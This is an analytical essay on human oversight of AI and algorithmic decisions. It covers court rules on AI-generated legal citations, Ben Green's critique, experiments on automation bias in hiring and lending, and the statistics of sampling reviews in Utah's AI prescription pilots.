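Courts have more specific rules. The American judge in *Mata* could apply an existing one, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which lawyers who sign a filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal basis. Some judges went further, including Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, who in May 2023 required lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its text against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

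Not every court thought such certificates were necessary. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024, leaving the ordinary duties in place. That year, the American Bar Association advised lawyers to base the amount of checking on the tool and the task. This advice is sensible, but lawyers must still judge how reliable the tool is, and Mata's lawyers misjudged it.

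In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases involving false citations. In one, 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The court decided that guidance alone was not enough and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical measures to ensure lawyers check their sources.

The advantage of these rules over a general duty of oversight is that they tell the lawyer exactly what to do and let an opponent repeat the check in a few minutes. They work much less well when a filing misdescribes a real case, because someone has to read the judgment to notice. Nobody seems to have compared filings in courts with and without certificates, so it is unknown whether certificates prevent errors or just make them easier to punish.

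### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that laws requiring human oversight can give false reassurance and make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they shouldn't use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Many allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. As Green reads the evidence, people mostly can't provide this oversight, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and often override it when it is right.

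Oversight can also shift the blame to the reviewer. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, calls a reviewer blamed this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that a phone had distracted the safety driver. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about its drivers' complacency. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

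Before a public agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show why the algorithm is suitable and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement, since deployers don't have to show that their reviewers catch errors.

One reply to Green is that the Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual reviewer, so it does less to shift blame than the policies Green had in mind. That is right about fines, but an employer can still dismiss the reviewer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) offers a second reply. It sets out what overseers need for oversight to work, namely the power to intervene, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. If the people in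 Green's evidence lacked some of these, the evidence is more a criticism of poor oversight than of oversight in general.

People may also want a human involved for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who has lost a benefit may need to explain a circumstance that the form had no box for, and an appeal to the same software would be useless. This is a good argument for letting people contest decisions, but it does not show that a reviewer who never meets them will notice mistakes.

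### Whether overseers correct bad recommendations

Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with advice from an AI system. Some had a system that discriminated, and others had one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Later interviews showed that participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and that they needed guidance on when to override the AI.

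In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested how biased AI advice affects hiring choices by having 528 people choose job candidates of different races. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters, but Gaudeul's results suggest that professional experience would not have helped much.

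Both experiments presented a kind of error that is very hard to see in a single case. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified, and an AI system shortlists 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A reviewer who looks at one rejected woman sees nothing odd, because the system also rejected 40 men with similar CVs. Across all 200 applicants, however, the gap is 20 percentage points, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 times. To catch this error, an employer needs someone to compare the results for men and women, because reviewing individual files more carefully would do little to reveal it.

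Public officials have sometimes done better. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert giving the same advice. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The paper suggests that the scandal may have made officials more alert.

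The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers see a computer-generated risk score for each report of child neglect and decide whether to investigate. For a time, a software glitch made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reported that workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval.

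These workers had information besides the score, including the call and the family's records. They were experienced, and the county expected them to use their judgment. Nobody assigned the wrong scores at random, so the affected cases may have differed in other ways, but the errors and their consequences were real. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits much better when the reviewer has only the system's output, as many people who approve a chatbot's drafts do.

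### Utah's acne prescriptions

A law can also reduce oversight in stages as a system builds up a record. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. The company's physicians approve every prescription at first and later check only a sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

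How much each stage can reveal depends on the number of cases. If reviewers recognise every wrong prescription they see:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of prescriptions reviewed. The table assumes one prescription per patient and a weekly sample of 20.

| Stage | Physician's role | 5% wrong | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients 1–100 | Approves before the patient gets the prescription | 99% | 63% | 10% |
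| Patients 101–500 | Reviews afterwards | Almost 100% | 98% | 33% |
| After patient 500 | Checks 20 a week | 64% a week | 18% a week | 2% a week |

The first stage would almost certainly expose a bad system, but it could easily miss an error rate of 1%. If the physicians find no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. A hundred error-free cases therefore rule out error rates above roughly 3%, and 500 rule out those above 0.6%. That may be good enough for a mild skin cream, but it would not be for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000.

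Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only 60% of wrong prescriptions, 500 cases without a detected error are compatible with an error rate of 1%. Automation bias makes this worse, because a physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve a wrong one. The pilot's record can't show that mistake, and the approval would count as evidence that the AI was right and as a reason to reduce supervision.

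Weekly samples are more useful for noticing that a system has become worse, for instance after a software update. Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, reviewers check 20 of them, and the error rate rises from 1% to 5%. One error in a sample isn't alarming, because this happens now and then at the old rate. If two or more errors in a week's sample trigger an investigation, false alarms will occur about once a year. After the error rate rises, it will take 3.8 weeks on average for an investigation to start, by which time about 190 patients will have received a wrong prescription. If the reviewers recognise only 60% of errors, it will take about 8 weeks, and about 420 patients will have received a wrong prescription.

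Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, samples differently. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a physician's review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, that means 100 checks. An alarm set at four errors would go off falsely about as rarely as in the previous example, but would detect the same deterioration after an average of 1.3 weeks and 67 wrong prescriptions. Detection is faster because the sample is larger, so a fixed number of checks that is adequate for a small pilot may detect problems too slowly in a popular service. The Doctronic pilot also shows that a service need not move quickly through the stages of review. When the state medical board worried about a lack of clinical oversight, the state replied in the Utah Department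 of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal.

Reviewing a sample of records won't reveal errors that the records don't show. For example, some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If the system doesn't ask about pregnancy and the patient doesn't mention it, the physician who reads the same answers will find nothing wrong with the prescription. Pharmacists' questions, patients' complaints, or calls to a few of the sampled patients might expose the problem.

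The agreement deals with Green's worry about blame better than most oversight rules do. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring the system, and its terms of service may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Because the company can't use its terms to shift the cost of a wrong prescription onto the patient, it has a financial reason to find out whether its physicians are catching errors.

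The company could test this oversight at little expense. For five of the 20 patients in each week's sample, the physician could choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, so that the AI couldn't influence the first judgment. The company could also add a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the files under review, much as airports project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. If the physicians caught 12 out of 20 of these errors, the company would have rough evidence for the 60% catch rate that the calculations above assumed.
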